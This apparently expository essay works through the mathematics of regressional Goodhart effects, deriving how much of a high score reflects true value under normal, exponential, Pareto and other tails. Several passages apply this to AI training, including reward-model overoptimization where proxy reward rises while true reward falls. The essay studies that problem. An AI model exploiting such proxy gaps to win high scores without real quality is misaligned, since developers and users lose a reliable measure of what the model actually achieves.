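# Partial recovery of true value when signal and noise have comparable tails

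## How much of a high score is real

People often choose among candidates using an imperfect score. For example, a reviewer's mark on a grant proposal reflects both the proposal's quality and the reviewer's error. A funder who picks the highest marks selects for both quality and favorable errors, so the winners are on average worse than their marks suggest. How much worse depends on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how often quality and error take extreme values. Nearly all of a very high score is real if extreme errors are far rarer than extreme quality, but a very high score is almost no evidence of quality if extreme errors are far more common. When the tails are similar, as they are for many ordinary pairs of distributions, only part of a high score is real.

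Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, give an example from AI safety. Someone needs a good research plan, draws documents at random from all possible documents of a certain length, and keeps one that a human rater scores very highly. The rater is fallible. Write V for the plan's true value, X for the rater's error (the noise) and U for the rating (the score):

U = V + X

The basic model assumes that V and X are independent, so knowing how good a plan is does not help predict how far the rater misjudges it. Thomas and Kwa expect real ratings to break this assumption. Suppose that values and errors are usually around 1, and one plan is rated 10. Its value may be 9 and its error 1, or the other way round, or both may be 5. All three cases give the same rating, and the distributions of V and X determine how likely each one is.

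*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) applies the same sum to research papers, strategic plans and the weights of neural networks. One example is the citation count, which institutions use as a proxy for how good a scientist is.

### Where the question arose

Three literatures separately arrived at treating a score as the sum of true value and noise. One concerns Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) divided the law into four mechanisms. In the one they called regressional, selecting on a proxy selects for both the goal and the difference between the proxy and the goal. They modelled the proxy as the goal plus normally distributed noise, and selected candidates whose proxy scores were above a cut-off. These candidates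 have higher goal values than candidates in general, but predictably lower ones than their scores. They regard this as unavoidable, because selecting on any inexact measure also selects for its error. The other mechanisms need something more, such as a relationship that changes at extreme scores, an intervention on the measure, or an opponent who games it.

Actuaries met the same problem in sharing losses. Suppose two people with independent risks pool their losses and must divide the total. Under one rule, each pays the expected size of their own loss given the total. If one person's loss is the true value V and the other's is the noise X, the total is the score, and the first person's payment is the expected true value given that score. Denuit, Ortega-Jiménez and Robert (2025), in *Conditional expectations given the sum of independent random variables*, study how this payment changes as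 the total grows. They ask whether it always rises, because a participant whose payment fell as the total rose could gain by exaggerating their loss.

The oldest work on this question is Bayesian. *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi, 2012) reviews fifty years of research on what to believe when an observation conflicts with prior information. Models built on normal distributions produce a compromise, which may agree with neither source. Heavy-tailed models typically produce an answer close to one source, and the other loses some or all of its influence as the conflict becomes extreme. Here the prior is the distribution of V and the observation is U. *Too Much Good News is Bad News* (Cunningham, 2026) gives the example of a product experiment, where a 2% improvement is persuasive but a 50% improvement suggests that somebody set up the experiment wrongly.

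### The value behind a given score

Suppose that V and X have densities f_V and f_X. Because they are independent, the joint density of a value v and an error x is the product f_V(v)·f_X(x). A score of exactly t forces the error to be t − v, so the pairs compatible with the score lie along a line, and the density along that line is f_V(v)·f_X(t − v). Dividing by the total along the line gives the conditional density of the value:

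f(v | t) = f_V(v)·f_X(t − v) / f_U(t), where f_U(t) = ∫ f_V(w)·f_X(t − w) dw

The denominator does not depend on v, so the numerator determines the shape of the conditional density. This is Bayes' rule, with f_V as the prior and f_X(t − v) as the likelihood of the score.

When a score t is far above the ordinary range, attributing more of it to the value v makes f_V(v) smaller, because larger values are rarer, but makes f_X(t − v) larger, because the error doesn't have to be so extreme. The most likely splits between value and error are those where the product f_V(v)f_X(t − v) is largest. Their position depends much more on how fast each density falls far from its centre than on its shape near the centre.

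The average of this conditional density is the conditional mean, the expected true value when the score is exactly t:

m(t) = E[V | U = t] = ∫ v·f_V(v)·f_X(t − v) dv / ∫ f_V(v)·f_X(t − v) dv

Denuit and colleagues work with this ratio. Because value and noise add up to t, m(t) also determines the expected noise, which is t − m(t).

In practice people more often accept everything above a cut-off. The threshold mean M(t) is the expected true value when the score is at least t. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write it as a similar ratio, in which the chance of a large enough error replaces the density of one particular error:

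M(t) = E[V | U ≥ t] = ∫ v·f_V(v)·P(X ≥ t − v) dv / ∫ f_V(v)·P(X ≥ t − v) dv

M(t) is also the average of m over all scores at or above t, weighted by how common each score is. If m levels off, M levels off at the same number. If m(t) is close to half of t, M(t) is close to half of the average accepted score, which is higher than t.

### Rules that look only at the score

A threshold is one of many ways to select on a score. The choice among them makes no difference to the value behind a given score.

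Let a rule give each candidate with score u a weight w(u), which may depend on u and on nothing else about the candidate. Before selection, the joint density of value and score is f_U(u)·f(v | u). After selection it is

w(u)·f_U(u)·f(v | u) / E[w(U)]

The weight changes how often each score appears. It leaves f(v | u) alone, because it multiplies every value behind the score u by the same factor. The expected value of what the rule selects is therefore

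E[w(U)·m(U)] / E[w(U)]

which is a weighted average of m. For a threshold, w is 1 above the cut-off and 0 below it. Taking the best of n independent candidates fits too: the losers' scores say nothing further about the winner's value once its own score is known, so the result is the average of m over the distribution of the highest score. Actuaries use the same identity when a company divides its capital between two lines of business. As Denuit and colleagues point out, it reduces a problem about two variables to a problem about the total alone.

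Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training language models on people's ratings, has an idealised form that belongs here as well. Kwa and colleagues describe its aim as the highest expected score after a deduction of β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's outputs have moved from the original model's. The ideal solution multiplies the original density by e^(U/β), a function of the score, provided that this factor has a finite mean. (With a Pareto tail in the score it does not, and no best solution exists.)

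No rule of this kind can achieve an average true value above m(t) at a score of t. If m(t) approaches a limit as t grows, any rule that accepts only very high scores will achieve an average true value close to that limit, however it chooses among them.

The invariance also bears on how to define a Goodhart effect. Manheim and Garrabrant define it as a collapse of the statistical relationship between goal and proxy. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to Garrabrant's earlier version of the classification, objects that in the regressional case the relationship between U and V still holds among the selected candidates. The objection is right for pure selection under this model, because anyone who knew f(v | t) beforehand can still use it. Selection does change the correlation between value and score within the selected group. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when that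 correlation tends to zero as selection tightens, and strong when it turns negative. But the correlation can shrink to zero within the top slice while m(t) keeps rising, as when value and noise are both normal, so a weak Goodhart's law in their sense does not mean that tighter selection has stopped raising expected true value.

All of this assumes that we are choosing among candidates that already exist. In an example from Manheim and Garrabrant, a teacher raises the scores by altering the grades, without selecting any pupils, so the old f(v | t) no longer predicts what the pupils know. Thomas and Kwa say that their treatment of optimisation as selection is a strong assumption, because a training algorithm has biases that the score does not capture.

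### Normal, exponential and Pareto tails

The tail of a distribution is the chance P(X > x) for large x, and three families cover most of what follows.

A normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation σ has a density proportional to e^(−x²/2σ²), and the square in the exponent makes its tail very thin. An exponential tail has the form e^(−λx), where λ is the rate. A Pareto tail, or power law, satisfies P(X > x) ≈ c·x^(−α), where α is the tail index and c is the tail constant. A larger λ or α means a thinner tail. Two Pareto tails with the same α can differ in height, which c measures. The mean is finite only if α is greater than 1. A Pareto density falls with power α + 1, and Denuit and colleagues call that number the index. The difference between two indices is the same under either convention.

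The following examples all have a standard deviation of 1 or slightly less.

| Distribution | Chance of exceeding 5 | Chance of exceeding 10 | Chance of exceeding 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 1.3 × 10^23 | 1 in 3.6 × 10^88 |
| Exponential, rate 1 | 1 in 148 | 1 in 22,026 | 1 in 485 million |
| Pareto, tail index 3, tail constant 1 | 1 in 125 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 8,000 |

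The normal row follows *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* by Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008), who calculated these probabilities after the finance chief of Goldman Sachs described the fund losses of August 2007 as 25-standard-deviation moves on several days in a row. The exponential and Pareto variables are nearly equally likely to reach 5, but the Pareto variable is about 60,000 times as likely to reach 20.

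Data from the ordinary range may not show which row applies, but a single extreme observation can. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, Taleb (2020) discusses how the partners of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management called its 1998 collapse a ten-standard-deviation event. Under a power law with tail index 2 on the same scale, such an event has a 1 in 203 chance. Someone who had given that power law a one in ten billion chance of being correct, and the normal distribution the remaining probability, should have switched to the power law after the collapse.

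How a high score splits between true value and noise depends on how likely each is to go one unit higher when it is already large. A normal variable that has passed 4 standard deviations has less than a 1% chance of having passed 5, and the chance falls with each further step. For the exponential variable with rate 1, the chance of going one unit further is 37% from any starting point. For the Pareto variable, the chance rises with the starting point, from 51% at 4 to 93% at 40.

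If value and noise have the same distribution, the shape of that distribution determines how the plan's rating of 10 is likely to divide between them. If both are standard normal, an even split of 5 and 5 has about 72 billion times the density of a split of 0 and 10. If both are exponential with the same rate, the two splits have exactly the same density. If both are Pareto with index 3, starting at 1, an uneven split of 1 and 9 is about 60 times as dense as 5 and 5. Thomas and Kwa locate the switch at the exponential tail, where the curves of equal probability change from bulging outwards to bending inwards. Cunningham illustrates the contrast with examples that draw on a textbook by Nair, Wierman and Zwart. If a group has a high average height, probably everyone in it is tall, but if it has a high average number of Twitter followers, probably one member has an enormous following and the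 rest are ordinary.

### Full recovery, full reversion and what lies between

The recovered share is the limit of m(t)/t as the score t grows, where m(t) is the expected true value of a candidate who scores t. Under full recovery, this share is 1 and the expected noise, t − m(t), stays at its ordinary mean E[X] even when the score is extreme. Under full reversion, m(t) returns to E[V], so candidates with enormous scores are, on average, no better than candidates in general.

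If value and error are independent, selecting scores of at least t cannot bring the mean value M(t) below E[V]. Thomas and Kwa (2023) give a short proof in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*. If the error is fixed at x, the condition U ≥ t becomes V ≥ t − x, and discarding low values of V cannot lower its mean. This is true for every x, so it is true on average. Denuit and colleagues prove a similar lower bound for m(t) at very high scores, when the noise density is bounded and eventually decreasing and the value's density is negligible compared with the score's.

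Partial recovery covers every case between no recovery and full recovery, and it takes three forms. In the first, the recovered share is strictly between 0 and 1. In the second, one of the two parts of the score levels off at a constant gap above its ordinary mean. In the third, one part grows without limit but becomes a vanishing fraction of t. In the last two forms, that part is the one with the thinner tail, which can be the value or the noise. A recovered share of 1 is therefore not enough for full recovery, because the expected error can stay inflated by a fixed amount, or keep growing, while m(t)/t goes to 1.

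Kwa and colleagues prove two theorems on the threshold mean, M(t). The first gives full reversion when the noise is heavy-tailed and the value's tail is thinner by more than a factor of t. The second shows that M(t) grows without limit when the noise has a tail thinner than every exponential and the value has no upper bound. It doesn't give the fraction of the score that is real, since M(t) would grow without limit whether that fraction were a tenth or nine tenths. Neither theorem covers exponential noise, or two Pareto tails whose indices differ by 1 or less. The table covers these cases and gives the missing fractions, assuming finite means.

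| Outcome as t grows | Pairs of tails that produce it |
|---|---|
| Full recovery | Pareto value with normal or exponential noise; two Pareto tails, the noise having the larger index by more than 1 |
| Partial: share between 0 and 1 | Two normal tails; two exponential tails with equal rates; two Pareto tails with equal indices |
| Partial: constant gap | Two exponential tails with unequal rates; one exponential and one normal tail; two Pareto tails with indices exactly 1 apart |
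| Partial: slow growth | Two Pareto tails with indices less than 1 apart, but unequal |
| Full reversion | Normal or exponential value with Pareto noise; two Pareto tails, the value having the larger index by more than 1 |

The entries for two Pareto tails come from Denuit and colleagues, whose results still hold if V and X are swapped because the sum is symmetric in V and X. The other entries follow from the conditional density.

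An example from El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows how a constant gap arises. Let the value v be uniform between 0 and 1 and the noise exponential with rate λ. For any score t above 1, the noise density f_X(t − v) is proportional to e^(−λt)·e^(λv). The factor e^(−λt) is the same for every v, so it cancels when the density is normalized. The density of the value given the score is therefore proportional to e^(λv), whether the score is 2 or 200. With λ = 1 its mean is 0.58, compared with 0.5 without selection. Choosing a candidate with a score above 1 raises the expected value, but selecting for an even higher score doesn't change it further.

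## A fixed fraction when value and noise are normal

If value and noise are both normal, each extra point of score adds the same fraction of a point to the expected true value. The variances of value and noise determine that fraction. The relationship is exact at every score, not only in the limit.

Let V have mean μ and variance σ², and let X have mean 0 and variance τ². (If the errors have some other known mean, subtract it from the score first.) The conditional density of the value is proportional to the product of two normal densities:

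f(v | t) ∝ exp( −(v − μ)²/2σ² − (t − v)²/2τ² )

Write y = v − μ and s = t − μ for the distances of the value and the score above the average. The exponent is −1/2 times a quadratic in y, and completing the square gives

y²/σ² + (s − y)²/τ² = (1/σ² + 1/τ²)·(y − σ²s/(σ² + τ²))² + s²/(σ² + τ²)

The last term does not contain y, so it cancels when the density is normalized. The rest is the exponent of a normal density whose mean and variance can be read off:

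m(t) = μ + (σ²/(σ² + τ²))·(t − μ)

Var(V | U = t) = σ²τ²/(σ² + τ²)

The fraction equals k/(1 + k), where k = σ²/τ² is the signal-to-noise ratio. It is one half when the variances are equal. Because k is a ratio of variances, the fraction falls to one fifth when the noise has twice the standard deviation of the value, and to one tenth when it has three times. The fraction is also the square of the correlation between value and score among all candidates. If that correlation is 0.9, candidates with a given high score have true values that are, on average, 81% as far above the mean as their score.

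The variance formula does not contain t, so if the model is right, a candidate who scores 20 is no harder to judge than one who scores 2. With σ = τ = 1, the standard deviation of the value is 0.71 at both scores.

Thomas and Kwa give a shorter argument in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* that explains both facts. They subtract cU from V, choosing c so that the remainder is uncorrelated with the score U. Jointly normal variables that are uncorrelated are also independent, so the remainder has the same mean and spread at every score. Adding cU back makes the mean of V given U a straight line with slope c = σ²/(σ² + τ²).

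### Two thousand trials

Suppose a health agency runs trials of 2,000 interventions. Their true qualities are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each intervention's score is its true quality plus an independent normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An intervention that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2, and its quality lies between 0.6 and 3.4 with 95% probability.

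The trials are unbiased, so if the agency repeated one many times, the results would average out to that intervention's true quality. But that average holds the quality fixed and varies the error, whereas the agency has a fixed score and wants to know the quality. Among 2,000 trials, it should expect about five scores above 4, but only about one in sixteen such batches would include a true quality above 4. Most of the five therefore scored above 4 partly by luck.

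Now suppose that half of the trials are small, and their errors have a standard deviation of 3. The expected quality for these is only a tenth of the score, so a score of 10 implies an expected quality of 1. If the agency ranks all the interventions by raw score, the small trials will take nearly every place in the top ten. If it ranks them by expected quality, the precise trials will take nearly every place instead. An intervention needs an expected quality of about 1.6 to be among the best ten of the 1,000 precise trials. To match that, a small trial would need a score above 16, which is more than five standard deviations above the mean. When the noise differs between candidates and the agency knows by how much, it should rank them by m(t) rather than t.

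The agency may not know which trials are the noisy ones. In that case, a higher score can be worse news:

| Score | Chance that the trial was precise | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.60 |
| 2.6 | 37% | 0.64 |
| 4.5 | 4% | 0.52 |
| 6.4 | 0.1% | 0.64 |
| 10 | almost 0 | 1.00 |

A precise trial rarely produces a score of 4.5, so that score is evidence that the trial was noisy. Between 2.6 and 4.5, this evidence outweighs the higher score, and expected quality falls. Above 4.5, the agency is nearly sure that the trial was noisy, and expected quality rises again by a tenth of a point per point of score. If noise levels followed a distribution with no upper limit, such as the log-normal, expected quality would eventually fall back towards its ordinary average. The error of a trial picked at random is not normal, even though each trial's error is normal given its noise level. The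 fixed fraction therefore applies only if the noise is normal and the agency knows its variance.

### Accepting everything above a cut-off

Because m is a straight line, the threshold mean M(t) is simply m evaluated at the average accepted score. To find that average, express the cut-off in standard deviations of the score, z = (t − μ)/√(σ² + τ²). The inverse Mills ratio is

h(z) = φ(z)/(1 − Φ(z))

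where φ is the standard normal density and 1 − Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z. It equals the mean of such a variable given that it exceeds z. The average accepted score is therefore μ + √(σ² + τ²)·h(z), and multiplying its excess over μ by the fixed fraction gives

M(t) = μ + (σ²/√(σ² + τ²))·h(z)

Suppose μ = 0, σ = τ = 1 and the cut-off is 4. Then z ≈ 2.83 and h(z) ≈ 3.12, so the average true value above the cut-off is M(4) ≈ 2.21, compared with an expected true value of m(4) = 2 for a score of exactly 4. The average accepted score is about 4.42, so the expected true value is half the score in both cases.

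For large z, h(z) is close to z + 1/z, so the difference between M(t) and m(t) is roughly σ²/(t − μ). The difference is 0.21 at a cut-off of 4 and 0.12 at a cut-off of 8. It shrinks because normal tails fall so fast that nearly everyone who passes a high cut-off has only just passed it.

### The correlation vanishes while the value keeps rising

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when value and noise are normal, the correlation between value and score among accepted candidates tends to zero as selection tightens. M(t) still grows without limit.

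Both are true. The correlation within a group equals the slope of the line that predicts value from score, multiplied by the spread of the scores and divided by the spread of the values. Selection on the score leaves the slope at σ²/(σ² + τ²). It also leaves most of the spread in the values, since candidates with identical scores still differ in quality. But the accepted scores bunch up just above the cut-off, and their spread shrinks towards zero. The correlation shrinks with it. For σ = τ = 1 and μ = 0:

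| Accepted candidates | Average true value | Spread of scores | Spread of true values | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Top 10% | 1.24 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| Top 1% | 1.88 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| Top 0.1% | 2.38 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| Top one in a million | 3.50 | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.19 |

The correlation measures how well the score ranks the accepted candidates against each other. It doesn't measure how the accepted group compares with the group a stricter or looser cut-off would select, which is what someone choosing a cut-off needs to know.

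The correlation also declines slowly. At a high cut-off it is roughly √k/z, and z grows only like the square root of the logarithm of the selectivity. El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot an example in which the noise is 1/256 as wide as the value, and the correlation stays substantial until the accepted fraction falls to around e^(−32,768), which no real selection process will reach.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also say that under their weak Goodhart's law, over-optimizing the measure is useless for the true goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), which argues for a limit on how hard developers optimize general-purpose AI, likewise says that optimization "becomes useless" as the correlation tends to zero. This is wrong for normal noise, even when the noise is wider than the value. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) distinguish a correlation that goes to zero from optimization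 that is useless. They call the law benign when the correlation goes to zero but the expected goal still rises to its maximum, and they reserve "weak" for cases where the expected goal stays below some lower limit. They treat the correlation as a first check only. Their main example of the benign case is normal value and noise, including when the two are correlated. Their lemma on the expected goal assumes that the value has the larger variance, but the derivation above shows that this condition is unnecessary when the variables are independent.

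### Evidence from reward models

Language-model developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then select or train for answers it rates highly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) applies the normal formula to this practice. In its experiments, a fixed "gold" reward model replaced human judges, and its ratings counted as the true value. The proxies were other reward models trained on its preferences. The paper proves the formula for a normal gold reward and independent noise. The formula is exact if the noise is normal and approximate if the noise is limited to a narrow range. The paper interprets the result as optimization being divided between true reward and noise in proportion to their variances.

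If independent normal noise were the only factor, gold reward would always rise with proxy reward. In the experiments it rose and then fell, so the paper concludes that either the noise breaks these assumptions or another mechanism is at work. It mainly suspects that optimization pushes the answers outside the range on which the proxy was trained, where the proxy's ratings mean less.

More recent work supports part of the normal model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) asked how much true reward a developer can gain from a given amount of preference data. They took 1,000 prompts with 600 answers each, had a reward model with 70 billion parameters judge up to 300,000 pairs of answers, and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on those judgments. The gain in gold reward grew like the square root of the smaller of two quantities,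 the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the optimized model from the original and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This law explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Aouad and colleagues conclude that reward optimization resembles the simple task of choosing from a series of independent normal variables with the help of noisy comparisons.

The square root of K also follows from the normal formula. Multiplying a normal score's density by e^(U/β) moves its mean without changing its variance, and a divergence of K pays for a move of √(2K) standard deviations. The value receives its fixed fraction of that move, which comes to

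gain in expected value = ρσ√(2K)

where ρ is the correlation between value and score among all candidates. A perfect score would gain σ√(2K), which is exactly the upper limit that Aouad and colleagues prove for a divergence of K. Independent normal noise lowers the curve by the factor ρ and doesn't bend it. The levelling-off that they find has a different source. A finite set of comparisons involves a finite set of answers, and the optimizer knows nothing about the quality of the others.

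It is less clear how far this supports the fixed fraction. Their noise affects the comparisons rather than being added to a score, and they measure the total gain rather than the expected reward for a given rating. A good fit over the range their optimization reached also doesn't show what happens in the far tail.

### Other thin tails

A fixed fraction also appears with tails thinner or somewhat thicker than normal ones, as long as the densities of value and noise have the same power p in the exponent, with p above 1. For large arguments, the density of the value then falls like e^(−a·v^p) and that of the noise like e^(−b·x^p). Normal variables have p = 2, a = 1/(2σ²) and b = 1/(2τ²). Powers between 1 and 2 give tails thicker than the normal but thinner than the exponential.

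For these densities the conditional mean has no simple exact formula, but the most probable split of a high score is easy to find. The density of a split into v and t − v is proportional to

exp( −a·v^p − b·(t − v)^p )

Attributing slightly more of the score to the value costs a·p·v^(p−1) per unit in the exponent and saves b·p·(t − v)^(p−1) on the error. At the most probable split the cost and the saving are equal, so v/(t − v) = (b/a)^(1/(p−1)), and the value's share of the score is

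v/t = b^(1/(p−1)) / (a^(1/(p−1)) + b^(1/(p−1)))

With p = 2 this is b/(a + b), which is the normal fraction again.

The most probable value can differ from the expected value, but the two shares agree in the limit if the likely splits all lie close to the most probable one, relative to t. Asmussen, Hashorva and colleagues (2017) establish this condition in *Tail asymptotics of light-tailed Weibull-like sums*. They study the chance that a sum of independent variables with such tails is very large, obtain the same shares, and find that splits far from them contribute a negligible part of that chance. Extra factors in front of the exponential, such as a power of v, leave the shares unchanged. Asmussen and colleagues trace the theory to Rootzén (1987) and to Balkema, Klüppelberg and Resnick (1993).

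The power p matters a great deal when value and noise differ in width. If the noise has the same tail shape as the value but is stretched by a factor of 2, then b = a/2^p and the ratio of value to noise is 2^(−p/(p−1)). The last column repeats the calculation for noise that is only 10% wider.

| Power p | Value's share, noise twice as wide | Value's share, noise 10% wider |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
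| 2 (normal) | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 1.5 | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| 1.1 | 0.0005 | 0.26 |

When the noise is twice as wide as the value, the value's share of a high score approaches one third for very large p, which is the value's width divided by the total width. As p falls towards 1, the wider variable takes nearly everything. Each extra unit attributed to a source lowers the log-probability by an amount that grows like v^(p−1), where v is the amount already attributed to that source. When p is large, this drop grows steeply, so a high score is most likely to be spread over both sources. When p is close to 1, the drop barely grows, so a source whose drop is even slightly smaller at the start supplies almost the whole score.

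These are limits, and when p is near 1 they are good approximations only for very large scores. With a share of 0.0005, a score of 100 gives a value of 0.05, which is well inside the value's ordinary range, where the tail formula does not apply. The score would have to reach 2,000 before the most probable value reached 1.

Asmussen and colleagues also give a general rule that covers tails of other shapes. If the densities fall roughly like e^(−ψ(x)), with a different function ψ for each variable, a large total most likely splits at the point where the two functions have equal slopes. One of their examples, ψ(x) = x·log x, gives a tail thinner than every exponential but thicker than e^(−x^p) for any p above 1. Let the value have this tail, and let the noise have the same tail stretched by a factor of 2. Setting the slopes equal gives

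log v + 1 = (log(x/2) + 1)/2

and therefore x = 2e·v², where e is 2.718. The noise grows like the square of the value, so the value grows only like the square root of the score, and its share goes to zero. Two variables can thus have tails of the same shape, differ by a factor of 2 in width, and still not divide a high score in fixed proportions.

### Unequal powers

Now let the value have power p and the noise a smaller power q, with both above 1. The value then has the thinner tail. The cost and the saving are equal when

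a·p·v^(p−1) = b·q·(t − v)^(q−1)

If v were a fixed share of t, the left side would grow faster than the right. So v must become small compared with t, and t − v is close to t. Solving for v gives

v ≈ (bq/(ap))^(1/(p−1)) · t^((q−1)/(p−1))

The exponent (q − 1)/(p − 1) lies between 0 and 1, so the expected value grows without limit, but its share of the score shrinks toward zero. Asmussen and colleagues give the same growth rate.

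With p = 2, q = 1.5 and a = b = 1, the value has a normal tail, the noise has a somewhat heavier one, and the exponent is 1/2. The most probable value is 3.5 at a score of 25, 7.2 at a score of 100 and 14.7 at a score of 400. Each time the score quadruples, the value roughly doubles, so its share of the score falls from 14% to 7% to 4%. Someone who selects on this score will keep finding better candidates by raising the cut-off, but the gap between their scores and their true value will keep growing.

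If the value has the heavier tail, the same calculation applies with value and noise swapped. The recovered share is then 1, and the expected noise still grows, but more slowly than the score.

### Why the power 1 is the dividing line

Thomas and Kwa's picture of the pairs (v, x) shows where this reasoning stops working. It has value on one axis and noise on the other, with contours joining points of equal probability density. With equal powers, each contour is a curve on which a·v^p + b·x^p is constant. The pairs that add up to the score t form a straight line from the point where the score is all value to the point where it is all noise.

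When p is above 1, the contours are convex, bulging away from the origin as circles and ellipses do. The line for the score touches the highest contour it reaches at a single point between the line's two ends, and that point is the most probable split. A wider noise distribution stretches the contours along the noise axis and moves the point towards the noise end, but as long as the contours bulge, the most probable split includes both value and noise.

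When p is below 1, the contours bend inwards. The calculation still finds a stationary point, but this is now the least probable split, and the density is highest near the ends of the line. With p = 1/2 and a = b = 1, splitting a score of 100 into 50 and 50 has 1/63 of the density of splitting it into 0 and 100. Each further unit from one source reduces the density by a smaller factor than the one before, so a high score most probably comes almost entirely from one source.

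In *Extreme deviations and applications*, Frisch and Sornette (1997) find the same boundary for sums of several variables. They study a fixed number n of independent variables with the same density e^(−f(x)) when their sum is very large. If f is convex and its curvature doesn't fade too quickly, every term is close to 1/n of the total, a pattern they call democratic localization. If f is concave, as it is for power laws, a single term supplies nearly the whole sum. This can happen even when the mean, variance and every higher moment are finite, as with a density that falls like x^(−log x), which lacks the required convexity.

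Thomas and Kwa think that most real quantities have heavier tails than the normal distribution. They warn that someone who uses a normal model by default may therefore get the wrong kind of answer, not just a slightly wrong fraction.

At p = 1 the contours are straight. Each further unit of value lowers the log-density by a, however much of the score is already value, and each further unit of noise lowers it by b. If a and b differ, the most probable split lies at one end of the line for the score. If they are equal, the contours run parallel to that line, so every split is equally probable and there is no peak from which to read off a share.

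## Exponential tails with equal rates

If value and noise both follow exponential distributions with the same rate, the expected true value is half the score, as it is for two normal variables with equal variances. The spread around this expected value grows in proportion to the score, whereas in the normal case it is the same at every score.

Let V and X both have the density λe^(−λx) for x ≥ 0. Neither can be negative, so a score of t means that the value v lies between 0 and t. For every such v,

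f_V(v)·f_X(t − v) = λe^(−λv)·λe^(−λ(t − v)) = λ²e^(−λt)

The right side does not contain v. Given the score, the value is therefore uniform on the interval from 0 to t, and

m(t) = t/2

SD(V | U = t) = t/√12 ≈ 0.29·t

Both formulas are exact at every score. The errors in this model are always positive and average 1/λ. If someone subtracts that average from every score, the expected true value at a corrected score of t is t/2 + 1/(2λ), and the recovered share is still one half.

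### Accepting everything above a cut-off

The threshold mean M(t) is half the average accepted score. To find that average, multiply the constant λ²e^(−λt) by the length of the interval, which gives the density of the score, f_U(t) = λ²te^(−λt). Integrating from t upwards gives

P(U ≥ t) = (1 + λt)·e^(−λt)

E[U | U ≥ t] = t + 1/λ + 1/(λ(1 + λt))

M(t) = t/2 + 1/(2λ) + 1/(2λ(1 + λt))

The last term vanishes as t grows, so M(t) approaches t/2 + 1/(2λ). Accepted scores exceed the cut-off by about 1/λ on average, however high the cut-off is, so the difference between M(t) and m(t) stays at about 1/(2λ) instead of shrinking to zero as it does in the normal case.

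Suppose that a funder receives 2,000 proposals, and that quality and error are both exponential with rate 1.

| t | Chance of scoring at least t | Expected value at exactly t | Standard deviation at exactly t | Expected value at t or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 11 | 2 | 1.15 | 2.60 |
| 10 | 1 in 2,000 | 5 | 2.89 | 5.55 |
| 20 | 1 in 23 million | 10 | 5.77 | 10.52 |

The funder should expect about one proposal to score above 10. A proposal that scores exactly 10 has an expected quality of 5, but its quality has a 10% chance of being below 1, the average for all proposals, and a 10% chance of being above 9. If quality and error were normal with standard deviation 1, the expected quality would also be 5, but the quality would have a 95% chance of being between 3.6 and 6.4.

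This wide spread also lowers the correlation between value and score among the accepted proposals. The correlation is 0.71 among all proposals and 0.17 among those that score at least 10, and at higher cut-offs it falls roughly like √3/(λt). M(t) keeps rising, so this is another case where stricter selection helps even though the correlation approaches zero.

### When the value has a ceiling

The proof of full reversion in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* requires subexponential noise, meaning that the sum of two independent errors is about twice as likely as a single error to exceed a high level. For exponential errors that ratio is 1 + λt, which has no upper limit, so their tail is too thin for the proof. Their tail is also too heavy for the theorem under which M(t) grows without limit, so the outcome depends on the value's own tail.

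In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's example, the true value is uniform between 0 and 1 and the noise is exponential. They attribute the plateau to the memoryless property of the noise. An error that has passed any level exceeds it by 1/λ on average, so raising the cut-off further has no effect.

The same thing happens when an exponential value has a ceiling. Suppose that values follow the exponential density up to B and never exceed it. For scores up to B, the value is uniform between 0 and t, as before. For any higher score it is uniform between 0 and B, so m(t) equals t/2 until the score reaches B and then stays at B/2. If no research plan can be worth more than 10, a plan rated 10 and a plan rated 50 have the same expected value of 5.

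### Errors in both directions

A Laplace variable has an exponential tail on each side of zero, with density (λ/2)·e^(−λ|x|). If value and noise are both Laplace with the same rate λ, and so the same scale 1/λ, the conditional density of the value given a positive score t is proportional to

e^(−λ(|v| + |t − v|))

For v between 0 and t, the two distances in the exponent add up to t, so the density is constant. If v lies a distance s beyond either end of that interval, they add up to t + 2s, and the density falls as e^(−2λs). The density is symmetric about t/2, so m(t) is exactly t/2.

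The true value falls outside the interval with probability 1/(1 + λt). With λ = 1 and a score of 10, this probability is 9%, split equally between true values above 10 and true values below 0. The standard deviation is then 3.22, compared with 2.89 in the one-sided case. As t grows, the threshold mean again approaches t/2 + 1/(2λ).

### Gamma variables with a common rate

A gamma variable with shape a and rate λ has a density proportional to v^(a−1)·e^(−λv). Shape 1 is the exponential distribution. If a is a whole number, the variable is a sum of a independent exponentials. Let V have shape a and X have shape b, with the same rate. Then

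f_V(v)·f_X(t − v) ∝ v^(a−1)·(t − v)^(b−1)·e^(−λt)

The exponential factors cancel as before, but the powers remain. Write p = v/t for the value's share of the score. Its density is proportional to p^(a−1)·(1 − p)^(b−1), which is the Beta(a, b) distribution. It doesn't contain t, so the share V/U is independent of the score U. The mean of a Beta(a, b) variable is a/(a + b), and therefore

m(t) = a·t/(a + b)

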